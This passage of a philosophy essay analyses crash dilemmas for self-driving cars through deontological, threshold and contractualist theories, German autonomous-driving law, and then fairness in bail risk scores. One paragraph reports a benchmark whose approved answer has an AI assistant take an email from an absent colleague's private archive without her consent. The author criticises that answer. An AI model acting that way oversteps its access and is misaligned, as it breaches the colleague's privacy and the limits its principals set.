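This is a decent reason to protect C, though perhaps not an absolute one. Kamm also asks about diverting a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city towards a country town with few people. The townspeople are as uninvolved as C, so anyone who would divert the missile can't think that being uninvolved always rules out redirecting a threat. Some people also have to walk in the road because it has no pavement.

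### What the passenger owes

With PAVEMENT ruled out, WALL has 0.15 fewer expected deaths than the next best option. Whether the car may choose WALL for that reason depends on what the passenger owes A and B.

The passenger benefits from the journey that created the danger. In 1996 Kamm imagined an ambulance that someone had to program in advance, either always to take dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if this meant hitting pedestrians, or never to do so. If merely choosing to ride in a dangerous machine makes someone liable to bear more of the danger, this supports WALL. But Kamm's 2020 argument about liability, as Nyholm reports it, concerns people who are at fault for being at risk. An ordinary passenger has done nothing reckless, while A and B may have stepped out without looking.

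A deontologist who distinguishes killing from failing to save can reject WALL and still accept that the driver of the hospital trolley has to stop, even though the passenger will die. That verdict also seems to support WALL, but the trolley's passenger dies of existing injuries, while WALL would kill a healthy passenger by driving the car into a wall.

The German commission discusses a similar case, in which a car on a hillside road meets children playing and could avoid them only by going over a cliff. Human drivers could decide for themselves whether to risk their own lives. The commission says that if a programmer decides for them, they are no longer autonomous, even if the decision is ethically correct. It therefore refuses to require car users to sacrifice themselves, but says that they must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

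Consent might answer the worry about autonomy. Kim and colleagues allow a plan to interfere with someone who has given informed consent to the risk. An adult who gets into the car knowing that it may choose WALL has arguably consented. A child in the back seat hasn't, and an adult with no other way home had little choice. A designer who is unconvinced can add a second constraint that forbids driving passengers into lethal obstacles, which leaves only BRAKE.

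### The German rules and the German statute

Several of the commission's twenty 2017 rules are constraints. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. The commission knew this could go wrong, for example if the damaged property was a tanker full of oil or a city's power supply, but preferred a workable rule to a better one that cars could not yet follow. PAVEMENT clearly fails Rule 9. That rule prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, and forbids people who help create the risks of traffic from sacrificing those who don't.

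Rule 9 nevertheless allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". This sounds a lot like offsetting. The commission points out that nobody yet knows who the victims will be, and adds the condition that such programming must reduce every road user's risk equally. It compares such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but was in their interest beforehand. Its members could not agree about cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and all that matters is saving as many as possible.

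In 2021 the German parliament added rules for autonomous vehicles to the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), which the justice ministry, the Bundesministerium der Justiz, publishes online. Section 1e(2), number 2, requires a vehicle to follow traffic rules and to have an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

- It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, it takes account of their importance and gives human life the highest priority.
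- If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it does not weight them further by personal features.

The Bundesministerium der Justiz text as amended in May 2026 has the same wording. Parliament thus adopted the ban on using personal features, but number 2 contains no ban on offsetting victims against one another and no special protection for uninvolved people. The number of people in danger is not a personal feature, so a car that compared only numbers would not break this ban. It might still break traffic rules by driving onto a pavement, and the constitution also protects human dignity.

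In number 5, the statute does give uninvolved people the same protection as people in traffic. Number 5 concerns manoeuvres ordered by the human who supervises the vehicle remotely. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger either group and bring itself to a safe stop.

The wording also leaves some cases open. A motorcyclist's helmet is probably not a personal feature, since the commission's examples are all characteristics of the person rather than things they wear. If so, Lin's targeting problem remains. It is also unclear whether a car may use age to estimate how likely a collision is to kill someone, if it then gives every death the same weight.

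### Traffic law and a duty of care

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, thinks designers already have most of the constraints they need. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he describes work with Ford that draws on traffic codes, appeal decisions and jury instructions. Drivers owe all other road users a duty of care, and fulfil it by following traffic law except when breaking it is necessary to avoid a collision. A car may therefore cross a double yellow line to avoid hitting a bicycle if nothing is coming the other way, but it may not speed just because everyone else does.

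If another road user breaks their duty, such as by running a red light, the car must still do everything physically possible to avoid hitting them, but it must not bring anyone else into the conflict. Gerdes thinks this removes the need to compare people's chances of injury, and that engineers can turn most of it into simple requirements, such as a safe following distance and a prudent speed.

If A and B stepped out unlawfully in the crash case, Gerdes's rule forbids PAVEMENT and requires the car to brake as hard as it can. The rule is less clear about WALL, because a designer also has obligations to the passenger, and Gerdes describes dilemmas as cases in which the car cannot meet its obligations to everyone. The rule also doesn't help much when the cause is a sinkhole or a mechanical failure, since nobody created the conflict.

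The proposal is practical because road users already know roughly what it requires. German law is stricter about ordinary driving. If a vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first stop safely, and can then suggest a manoeuvre for its human supervisor to approve. But traffic law can assign blame badly, as when a child runs after a ball or a town builds a fast road without crossings. And in Gerdes's clearest example, the other lane is empty. If crossing the line instead carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting an oncoming car, a strict ban on involving others would require the car to hit the bicycle.

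### How much risk a constraint allows

Trolley cases do not establish how risky an act must be before a constraint forbids it. If the duty not to kill prohibits any act that might kill someone, then it prohibits driving.

Kim and colleagues come close to the opposite extreme. In one of their examples, a pedestrian runs in front of a fast car while another car follows closely. Not braking is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. Braking might cause a crash with the car behind, but the driver can rationally believe that it might not, however likely a crash is. Only the failure to brake violates anyone's autonomy, so the driver must brake.

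This verdict is sensible, but it would be the same if the car behind held five people and a fatal crash was 99% likely. In the crash case, C has a 0.30 chance of surviving PAVEMENT. If that includes some chance of escaping unhurt, PAVEMENT passes the autonomy test, as do BRAKE and WALL, at least in the paper's simplified version of the test. The filter then removes nothing, and PAVEMENT is chosen because it has the fewest expected deaths.

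A limit somewhere between these extremes has its own problem, which Frank Jackson and Michael Smith identified in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop the skier is to shoot. The skier may be a murderer or may be innocent. An absolutist might allow the shot if the probability of innocence is low enough. If a second skier threatens another ten people, each shot can be within the limit while the probability of killing at least one innocent person by shooting both is above it. Each shot is then permissible, but shooting both skiers is not.

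The same thing happens with cars. Suppose a rule forbids a car from imposing more than a 0.01 risk of death on an uninvolved person, and some emergency manoeuvre imposes a risk of 0.008. The rule allows one such manoeuvre. Two of them, near different people, have about a 0.016 chance of killing somebody. If a designer approves a thousand of them at once for a fleet, a death is almost certain.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that constraints protect individuals, so nobody should add up risks to different people in this way. If each bystander faces only a 0.008 risk of death, the car has wronged none of them. This reply fits the idea behind constraints well, but it needs a limit on each person's total risk, not just on the risk from each manoeuvre. A street vendor exposed to that risk a hundred times would have about a 55% chance of being killed.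 No single car could track this total, though a regulator might be able to estimate it.

Threshold deontologists think a constraint holds only until breaking it would prevent enough harm, so it may be wrong to kill one person to save five but permissible to kill one to save a million. One way to apply this to risk is to let a car impose a risk r on an uninvolved person only if doing so reduces everyone else's expected harm by at least k · r. This is the expected-harm rule when k is 1, and it approaches an absolute ban as k grows.

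Compared with BRAKE, PAVEMENT prevents 1.00 expected deaths among the other three people and imposes a risk of 0.70 on C, a ratio of about 1.4. If k is 5, PAVEMENT is forbidden unless C's risk is 0.20 or lower. Someone who rejects PAVEMENT at 0.70 but allows it at 0.10 can use the formula to state the risk at which their answer changes. The formula also avoids Jackson and Smith's problem, because if two manoeuvres each prevent five times the risk they impose, the two together also prevent five times their combined risk.

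Nobody can say why k should be 5 and not 6, but a threshold, like a speed limit, can be reasonable even if a slightly different one would be too. A more serious problem is that enough small benefits will outweigh any finite k. If bruises count as harm, the car could endanger C to spare a large enough crowd some bruises, which is the result that made simple addition look wrong. A threshold deontologist can exclude minor harms from the comparison, but then has to decide which harms are minor.

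The threshold rule differs from consequentialism with an extra weight on killing, though critics may suspect they are the same. The two can lead to different decisions when one killing would prevent others. Suppose a car could kill one bystander and thereby stop two other cars from each killing one. A consequentialist who counts each killing as five deaths would weigh 5 for the one killing against 10 for the two prevented, and approve. The threshold rule forbids the killing because it would prevent only two deaths, which is below the threshold of five.

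### When a programmer decides beforehand

In the trolley problem, a bystander who leaves the switch alone allows harm rather than doing it. A car's designer must choose whether to program it to brake in its lane or to swerve, and either instruction is an act. If every option therefore counts as doing harm, a ban on doing harm forbids all of them or none, and the designer may as well minimise the total harm.

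But deciding in advance to allow a harm does not turn allowing it into doing it, because the distinction depends on how the harm comes about. A hospital director who writes a rule forbidding surgeons to kill patients for their organs knows that some people will die waiting for transplants, but the director hasn't killed them.

The reply works less well for cars, because a car that hits A and B does harm regardless of who made the decision, just as the driver of the hospital trolley would do harm by carrying on. The case against PAVEMENT has to rest on C being uninvolved. That depends on where C was standing, which is the same whether a programmer or a driver decides.

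A programmer can object that C does not exist yet. When the company writes the code, there are only people who sometimes walk on pavements and sometimes cross roads, and a rule allowing PAVEMENT might make all of them safer. The commission's comparison with vaccination seems to allow this argument when a rule reduces everyone's risk equally. Yet the commission also holds that any killing by an autonomous vehicle is wrong. It tries to reconcile these positions by comparing the car to an airbag. A death caused by a faulty airbag remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise such risks.

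The airbag is a poor comparison for PAVEMENT, because an airbag that kills someone has malfunctioned, whereas a car that follows a rule of swerving into bystanders has worked as designed. The commission notes that a human driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable. A designer who had months to think about the decision could hardly claim the same excuse.

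## Rules that could be justified to each person

A designer can tell C that PAVEMENT saves lives overall, but C can object that it does not save C's. Contractualists think the designer owes C a better reason than the number of lives saved. But they disagree about how to find out which rules everyone could accept, and in the crash case the choice of method changes what the car does.

John Rawls imagined people choosing rules behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows which affected person they will be. He argued that they would use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best. Harsanyi's choosers are behind a similar veil but assume an equal chance of being anyone, so they prefer the option with the best average outcome. In T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), there is no veil and people know who they are. An act is wrong, in his theory, if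 every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject.

| Test | BRAKE | PAVEMENT | WALL | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk to any one person (Rawls) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | BRAKE |
| Average risk (Harsanyi) | 0.263 | 0.188 | 0.225 | PAVEMENT |
| Strongest complaint (Scanlon) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | BRAKE |

The complaints in the last row are calculated by subtracting the lowest risk a person faces under any option from the risk that person faces under the option in question. A faces a risk of 0.50 under BRAKE and none under PAVEMENT, so A's complaint against BRAKE is 0.50, and B's is the same. The passenger faces a risk of 0.80 under WALL and 0.05 under either alternative, so the passenger's complaint against WALL is 0.75. Scanlon offered no such formula, and subtracting risks leaves out other things that could make a rejection reasonable, such as who caused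 the danger.

### Leben's maximin car

In Leben's *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the car's program picks the action a self-interested person would agree to from a fair bargaining position. Leben adopts Rawls's assumption that such a person would use maximin.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through an example with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car slows down, it hits the pedestrians, who each have a 0.05 chance of surviving. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 0.01 chance of surviving. In each case, everyone else has a 0.99 chance. The program compares the lowest chance of survival under each action, 0.05 for slowing down and 0.01 for swerving, and selects the action with the higher one. The car therefore slows down and hits the pedestrians, with about 3.8 expected deaths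 against 1.0 for swerving. If the 0.05 and the 0.01 are swapped, the car swerves, although the expected deaths for each action hardly change.

Maximin also disregards the number of people helped when applied to search and rescue drones, another use Leben has in mind in *Ethics for Robots*. Suppose a drone can reach either one swimmer, whose chance of survival without help is 0.10, or five others, who each have a 0.20 chance, and help raises anyone's chance to 0.90. Maximin sends the drone to the one swimmer, which gives 1.9 expected survivors. Sending it to the five would give 4.6.

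Under maximin, people also seem to benefit from being more vulnerable to injury. In the example, the car avoids the wall because hitting it would be so dangerous to the passenger, and it would avoid a motorcyclist without a helmet for the same reason. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben replies that these dilemmas are rare and that precautions help in all other situations. The earlier helmet calculation supports his point about incentives, but a rider with a helmet could still call the rule unfair.

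### Ten people at 0.50 or one at 0.51

Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects Leben's answer. A small example shows the problem. One option gives ten people a 0.50 risk of death, the other gives one different person a 0.51 risk, and each leaves everyone else safe. Maximin endangers the ten because the highest risk anyone faces is then 0.50 rather than 0.51, so it accepts 5 expected deaths rather than 0.51. It would make the same choice if the first group had ten thousand people.

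Leben replies to this sort of case that people who really didn't know who they would be might favour maximin, and that any moral rule gives some counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. I doubt the second reply helps much, since it would excuse almost any rule.

A more technical reply is to adopt leximin, which compares the next worst-off people when two options tie for the worst-off. Leben's program has a similar step. When actions tie on the lowest chance of survival, it removes that figure and compares the remaining ones, and if nothing separates the actions, it picks at random. The result can depend on whether a program removes one instance of the tied figure or all of them. Suppose the lone person's risk is also 0.50. If the program removes one 0.50 from each side, nine remain among the ten and none on the other side, so it protects the ten. If it removes every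 0.50, only safe people remain on both sides, so it picks at random.

But 0.50 and 0.51 don't tie, so leximin gives the same answer as maximin in the original example. A designer could round every risk to the nearest tenth, which may be as much precision as a car's estimates can support. Leximin would then protect the ten. However, if ten people were at 0.54 and one at 0.56, the risks would round to different tenths, and leximin would again protect the one.

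### What a self-interested person would choose behind the veil

Someone with an equal chance of being any of the eleven people would have about a 45% chance of dying under the option maximin selects, and less than 5% under the other. Maximin's option therefore looks like an odd choice for a self-interested person. It looks odder still if the choice is between a million people each facing a 0.50 chance of death and one person facing a 0.51 chance. To avoid a one-in-a-million chance of being the person at 0.51, the chooser accepts a near certainty of being at 0.50.

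Keeling draws on the standard axioms of expected utility theory. One of them, continuity, implies that a sufficiently small chance of the worst outcome should not outweigh a real improvement in everything else. People seem to reason this way when they cross a road to buy coffee. Maximin conflicts with this principle because it gives the worst position the same importance however unlikely the chooser is to occupy it.

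Ordinary caution can't justify maximin in the crash case either. A cautious investor may accept a lower average return to avoid ruin, but the crash table has only two outcomes, living and dying. With an equal chance of being each of the four people, the cautious choice is the option with the lowest chance of dying, which is PAVEMENT at 0.188. Anyone who defends BRAKE has to deny that the choice behind the veil is a gamble with equal odds.

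Rawls did deny this. He thought his choosers had no basis for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy. He also recommended maximin only under special conditions, in which choosers care little about doing better than the guaranteed minimum and the other options include intolerable outcomes. These conditions fit the choice of a society's basic institutions, which was his subject, better than they fit a crash. The minimum that maximin guarantees A and B is a one-in-two chance of being killed, and they would certainly care about improving on that.

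Harsanyi's equal odds are also open to challenge. They express impartiality and are not meant to describe the situation of the street vendor who stands on the pavement all day. Harsanyi can say that a fair choice should ignore the vendor's occupation, but the vendor will bear the extra risk, and telling him that he might have been someone else does little to justify it to him.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*, Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023) tested what people choose when they don't know their own position. They ran five studies with 2,508 participants in total. In the basic set-up, a group of four harvested trees, some in dense fields and others in sparse ones, with help from an AI assistant. Participants chose whether the assistant should maximise the group's total harvest, which meant mostly helping those who already had dense fields,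 or give priority to the worst-off. Some participants knew their own position when they chose and others did not.

Participants behind the veil chose to prioritize the worst-off more often than those who knew their position. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after they had learned how it would affect them and had a selfish reason to change it. Neither attitudes to risk nor political preferences adequately explained the results. People behind the veil also mentioned fairness without prompting more often.

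This supports using the veil to get people to set their own interests aside, but it is weaker support for Rawls's argument than it might appear. Rawls and Harsanyi both wanted to derive a fair rule from self-interest under ignorance, whereas these participants seem to have already cared about fairness. Giving a disadvantaged player more wood is also very different from accepting 5 expected deaths to avoid 0.51, so someone could favour the worst-off in the game and still reject maximin for a car.

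### Complaints without a veil

Scanlon's test gives the same answer as maximin about the crash, but for a different reason, and the two can give different answers in other cases. Suppose the passenger faces a 0.80 risk under one option and 0.78 under another, but the second option also exposes an otherwise safe pedestrian to a 0.60 risk. Maximin favors the second option because its highest risk is lower. Scanlon's test favors the first, because the passenger's complaint against it is only 0.02, while the pedestrian's complaint against the second is 0.60. That seems right to me, because the passenger is badly off either way and the car can do almost nothing about it.

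Measuring complaints against the best alternative has a cost, which is that an option nobody would choose can change the result:

| Option | Person P's risk | Person Q's risk |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Y | 0 | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.90 | 0 |

With only X and Y available, P has a complaint of 0.40 against X and Q has a complaint of 0.30 against Y, so the car should choose Y. Adding Z gives Q a much better alternative to Y, which raises Q's complaint against Y to 0.50, so the car should now choose X. If a planner generates many possible paths, its choice could therefore depend on whether one terrible path happened to be among them. A designer could limit the comparison to paths that someone might reasonably propose, but would need a separate argument for which paths qualify.

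The problem about B in the utilitarians' reply also applies to the complaint test. Because the test compares individual complaints, the car brakes whether one, two or twenty pedestrians are in the road. Following the test would also endanger the ten in the example against Leben.

Limited aggregation is meant to fix this without going back to adding up every harm. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, adapts a version from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. Other things being equal, it minimises the sum of expected harms, but counts a harm only if the claim it supports is strong enough compared with the competing claims. In Kauppinen's example, a driver must risk either permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or starting a rock slide that will destroy a thousand parked cars. He thinks the driver should risk the rock slide, because claims to parked cars are too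 weak to count against a claim to a working arm.

The ten people at 0.50 now win easily, since each has a claim nearly as strong as that of the person at 0.51. The crash case is closer. A and B each have a claim of 0.50 in favour of PAVEMENT over BRAKE, and C has a claim of 0.70 the other way. A claim of 0.50 is about 71% as strong as one of 0.70. If that is strong enough to count, the claims of A and B add up to 1.00 and the car should mount the pavement, as the utilitarian said. If it isn't, only C's claim counts and the car should brake. WALL is not the best option on either assumption. Kauppinen leaves the comparison of claims to judgment, so a programmer can't work out what to do with C from the principle alone.

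Another known problem is consistency. Suppose enough lost legs outweigh a death, and enough lost fingers outweigh those legs, but the death outweighs any number of lost fingers. A program that compares options two at a time could then cycle through the three without settling on one.

### Who created the danger

The strength of a person's complaint may also depend on what they did beforehand. In one of Kauppinen's cases, three students race each other home from a party and jump over a wall into the path of a truck. Ricky, the driver, can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer at Sven, even to save three people, because the students' recklessness created the danger. He thinks Sven shouldn't have to bear the consequences of their fun, not that the students deserve to be hit. He contrasts them with marathon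 runners who stray into traffic because of misleading signs and had no way of knowing they were off the route.

Kauppinen's argument is about rights and liability rather than agreement, but a contractualist can use it by discounting the complaints of people who knowingly created the risk. If A and B behaved like the students, BRAKE becomes easier to justify to them. The same may be true of the passenger, to a lesser degree. Kauppinen argues that designers should, by default, put the higher chance of harm on the vehicle's user rather than on an innocent outsider. In the crash case, the passenger's complaint of 0.75 must be discounted by more than a third to fall below A's 0.50, at which point WALL has the weakest complaint against it. That seems a large discount for an ordinary commuter with no other way to get to work.

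A car would also have to recognise who was responsible, but a reckless student and a lost runner look much the same from the road. Kauppinen thinks humans are better than machines at such quick judgments, and counts this as one reason to restrict automated driving where vehicles interact a lot with people.

### Claims of different strength in a working planner

In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) proposed Ethical Valence Theory, a decision procedure in which every road user has a claim on how the car behaves. The claim is stronger if the person would suffer a worse injury. Each person also has a *valence*, a rank for how socially acceptable it is to satisfy that person's claim. The designer picks a *moral profile*, which sets how the car balances the people inside it against everyone else.

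The theory takes two restrictions from Scanlon. Nobody can object that a rule makes the total outcome worse, and each objection must concern what happens to a single person. But Scanlon asked people to assess principles, whereas the car assesses claims directly and acts on a principle its designers have already chosen. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the designers' principle may not pass Scanlon's test. They describe the result as something like consequentialism about acts within contractualist limits.

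Their example has a car with a child and two adults inside. It can hit another car, a child on foot or a wall. The child on foot has the highest valence. Evans and colleagues try two profiles:

- *Risk-averse altruism* protects the road user with the highest valence, as long as the risk to the car's own passengers is not severe.
- *Threshold egoism* protects the passengers, as long as the risk to someone with a higher valence is not severe.

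At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), every collision counts as severe. The altruistic car runs over the child, because this gives its passengers an expected harm of 2.46, compared with 7.02 for hitting the other car and 12.64 for hitting the wall. The harm score multiplies the change in speed by a factor for vulnerability. The egoistic car hits the wall. At 7.5 metres per second, hitting the wall or the child on foot no longer counts as severe, so the altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic car hits the child.

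At the speed where most is at stake, the profiles do roughly the opposite of what their names suggest. Each has a sharp threshold, and once the car crosses it, the decision depends only on the other party's interests. Evans and colleagues mention that a designer could instead minimise a mixture of both parties' harms. The threshold comes from accident statistics that don't adjust for a pedestrian's age, which matters when the pedestrian is a child.

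Valences are hard to justify to each person. The sample ranking draws on survey evidence that western societies prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable, and it places an adult on foot below an old person in a car. Telling the adult that other people care less about adults would describe a social attitude without giving the adult a reason to accept the rule. Evans and colleagues note that the German commission's ban on personal features would exclude such rankings, and suggest ranking types of road user by vulnerability instead. A driver could accept a cyclist's greater vulnerability as a reason, since the driver would want the same protection when cycling.

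### Before the crash or after it

All the complaints so far have been about risks, but C, who faces a 70% risk of death, will either die or survive. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a complaint *ex ante*, by the chances each person faced when someone chose the rule, or *ex post*, by what happened to them under it.

In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick discusses a million children who will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save all of them but leave each with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 0.999 chance of staying healthy and a 0.001 chance of dying. Judged by each child's prospects beforehand (ex ante), the second vaccine may well be better for every child, and Frick thinks that this justifies choosing it. But about a thousand children would die, and judged by the actual outcomes (ex post), each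 of them would have a much stronger complaint than any child would have about a limp from the first vaccine.

Cars that approach crossings slightly faster raise the same question. If each approach adds a one-in-a-million risk of death, a pedestrian who meets a hundred such cars a year has an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that year. The pedestrian may accept this in return for quicker journeys as a passenger. But after a hundred million approaches, about a hundred people are dead, and nobody else had more than some time at stake. A strict ex post test would therefore forbid the faster setting. It would also seem to forbid most driving, since driving always kills somebody and no single person's loss from staying at home is as bad as death. Defenders of the ex post view can reply that a world without transport would also be very bad for some people, but this doesn't justify trips made for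 small conveniences, which make up most traffic.

The ex ante test has the opposite fault, because it permits too much. If everyone were equally likely to be A, B, C or the passenger, PAVEMENT would lower everybody's chance of dying and nobody could complain. It would also benefit some people with somewhat unequal chances. PAVEMENT lowers the risk to each of the two pedestrians in the road by 0.50 and raises the bystander's by 0.70, so it benefits anyone whose chance of being the bystander is less than about 71% of their chance of being one of the pedestrians. The street vendor's chance is probably higher than that, which gives him a complaint before any crash occurs.

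Frick recognised a harder case, in which doctors could save many lives by experimenting fatally on a few people picked by lottery. Before the lottery, the scheme might lower everyone's risk of death, but it seems monstrous. Frick breaks a plan into its steps and asks whether each action could be justified, at the time, to the people it affects. The doctors can't justify the experiment to someone who has already lost the lottery. The vaccine passes this test because nobody has to do anything further to the children who turn out to be unlucky.

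PAVEMENT looks more like the experiments, because the plan has a later step in which the car drives at C. A manufacturer might object that this step is not an action, because the programmers finished their work months ago, when C was not yet any particular person, and no human has decided anything since.

If this objection succeeded, doctors could make the lottery acceptable by building a machine to collect the losers, but automation can't make that much moral difference. Frick's test is better read as covering whatever the system will foreseeably do to an identifiable person, which means C can object when the car turns. A and B can also object to BRAKE at that moment, so the comparison goes back to 0.50 against 0.70. On this reading, the ex ante argument for PAVEMENT fails unless the claims of A and B can be added together.

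### Approximating an agreement cheaply

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems should approximate the agreement people would reach, and put more effort into this when a situation is unusual and the stakes are high. Actual negotiation takes the most resources, and a car has no time to negotiate with the people it is about to endanger. A system can also simulate the negotiation, work out what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or apply a rule that earlier agreements support.

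One of their formulations borrows the economist John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. The system chooses the method m with the highest value of

E[ Πᵢ Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ) ]

Here xₘ is the arrangement the method produces, Δuᵢ is how much person i gains from it compared with not cooperating, and C is the cost of using the method. Π multiplies these gains together, and E averages over what the system doesn't know about people's interests. A simulated negotiation is worth running if it is likely to improve the agreement by more than C.

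The approach can explain exceptions that a rule's wording doesn't allow. If a town bans noise after 10 p.m. but all the affected neighbours have agreed to a New Year's Eve party, enforcing the ban protects nobody. A system that treats the ban as an easy substitute for getting the neighbours' agreement would permit the party.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models, using 240 invented cases in which an AI agent could break a rule. In half of the cases, breaking it would benefit everyone and do little harm. In the rest, it would do more harm for a small benefit to one party. Models told to apply rules used little computation but did badly when breaking the rule was the right answer. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly always right but used the most computation. Models told to choose between the two methods used an intermediate amount of computation and tended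 to be accurate.

The scores measure how well the models follow instructions more than how well they reason about morality. Levine and colleagues set the correct answers themselves by asking what would be mutually beneficial, and the negotiation prompt instructed the models to maximise mutual benefit and ignore other ideas about morality. In one case, an assistant needs an email from the private archive of Chloe, a colleague who is away and unreachable. The official answer is to retrieve it, because the project will bring her a bonus and job security. Chloe might well agree, but nobody has asked her, and the assistant judging whether she would consent works for the manager who wants the email.

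The crash case fits the formula poorly. With BRAKE as the baseline, PAVEMENT helps A and B, does nothing for the passenger and harms C. The passenger's gain of zero makes the whole product zero, and WALL also scores zero because it does nothing for C. This kind of bargaining is meant to find arrangements that leave everyone better off, and none exist half a second before a crash. Such arrangements may exist when the designer is choosing a rule for the fleet. The street vendor could accept a small risk from swerving cars if the same agreement made all cars drive more slowly beside busy pavements.

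The negotiation would therefore have to take place long before the crash, either among real people or in simulation, and the car would store the result as a rule. Whether a poll could replace the negotiation is a separate question. Levine and colleagues want systems to return to fuller bargaining when a stored rule no longer fits the circumstances. A car can't do that in an emergency, so its designers would have to review crashes afterwards and reopen the agreement.

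## Deciding when the theories disagree

A court deciding on bail has hours rather than half a second, and it can hear the defendant. But if it detains everyone above a certain risk score, it makes an automated decision just as the car does. Bail also raises the question of whether a rule can be unfair to a group, which the crash case left out.

Suppose a score sorts 200 defendants, 100 from each of two groups, into a high band and a low band. In both groups, 60% of the people in the high band and 20% of those in the low band will reoffend if the court releases them.

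| | High band | Of these, would reoffend | Low band | Of these, would reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Group 2 | 20 | 12 | 80 | 16 |

Each reoffence counts as 2 units of harm. Each detention counts as 1, even if the person would have reoffended. The court can detain the whole high band (DETAIN) or release everyone (RELEASE). Under DETAIN, the court holds 70 people and 26 reoffences still occur, so the total harm is 70 + (2 × 26) = 122. Under RELEASE, 68 reoffences occur, so the total harm is 2 × 68 = 136.

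Under DETAIN, the court detains 20 of the 60 people in group 1 who would not have reoffended (33%), but only 8 of the 72 in group 2 (11%). This share is called the false positive rate. The court could lower group 1's rate to 11% by releasing two thirds of the people in that group's high band, chosen by lot (EQUALISE).

| Policy | People detained | Detained who would not have reoffended | Reoffences | Total cost | False positive rate, groups 1 and 2 |
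|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETAIN | 70 | 28 | 26 | 122 | 33% and 11% |
| EQUALISE | about 37 | about 15 | 46 | about 129 | 11% and 11% |
| RELEASE | 0 | 0 | 68 | 136 | 0% and 0% |

### Why an accurate score errs unevenly

Figures like these caused a public dispute in 2016, after the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in Broward County, Florida. As Long recounts in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), ProPublica found that COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of the black defendants who were not rearrested as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants who were not rearrested. The makers of COMPAS replied that black and white defendants with the same score had roughly the same chance of rearrest, a property called calibration.

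Both claims were correct. Police had rearrested 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones, and a calibrated score will nearly always produce unequal false positive rates when groups differ in this way. The invented score is also calibrated, since the high band means a 60% risk in both groups, but 40% of group 1 would reoffend, compared with 28% of group 2. More of group 1 is in the high band, so more of its members are mistakenly detained. Group 1 also has fewer people who would not reoffend, so a larger share of those people are detained.

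The relationship follows from the definitions:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

FPR is a group's false positive rate, and p is the share of the group that would reoffend. PPV is the share of the group's detainees who would have reoffended, and FNR is the share of its reoffenders whom the court releases. Under DETAIN, the false positive rate is 0.40/0.60 · 0.40/0.60 · 0.75 = 0.33 for group 1 and 0.28/0.72 · 0.40/0.60 · 0.43 = 0.11 for group 2.

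*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if two groups have the same positive predictive value but reoffend at different rates, their false positive rates can be equal only if their false negative rates differ. The false negative rates differ under EQUALISE, which releases 75% of group 1's reoffenders and 57% of group 2's, whereas DETAIN releases 25% and 57%. According to *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), the conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly.

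### Three readings of the gap

A consequentialist will choose DETAIN, which costs least. Long gives a general formula for the risk above which detention has the better expected result:

p* = (TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN)

TN is the value of rightly releasing someone, FP of wrongly detaining them, TP of rightly detaining them and FN of wrongly releasing them. With values of 0, −1, −1 and −2 respectively, the threshold is 0.50, which lies between the low and high bands. EQUALISE produces a lower total value because it releases some people above the threshold.

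The threshold should differ between groups if detention harms one group more, and Long thinks there are many reasons to believe it is worse for black defendants and their communities. If the harm of each detention were 1.3 in group 1, the threshold there would be 0.65 and the court should release everyone in that group. The false positive rate would then be 0% in group 1 and 11% in the other group, so this argument for different thresholds does not support equal false positive rates.

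Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, object that even fairness measures based on outcomes are a very narrow kind of consequentialism, because these measures count only the people the system decides about and only the immediate result. This matters a lot here because detaining someone in the high band saves only 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20. If jail makes people lose their jobs and adds more than 0.10 later reoffences per detainee, DETAIN becomes worse than RELEASE, and none of the usual fairness measures would show this.

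Deontologists look for a duty that the court owes. As *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) explains, they see an unfair act as a breach of duty. One candidate is the duty to ignore group membership. Card and Smith write it as

π(y | x, A = 0) = π(y | x, A = 1)

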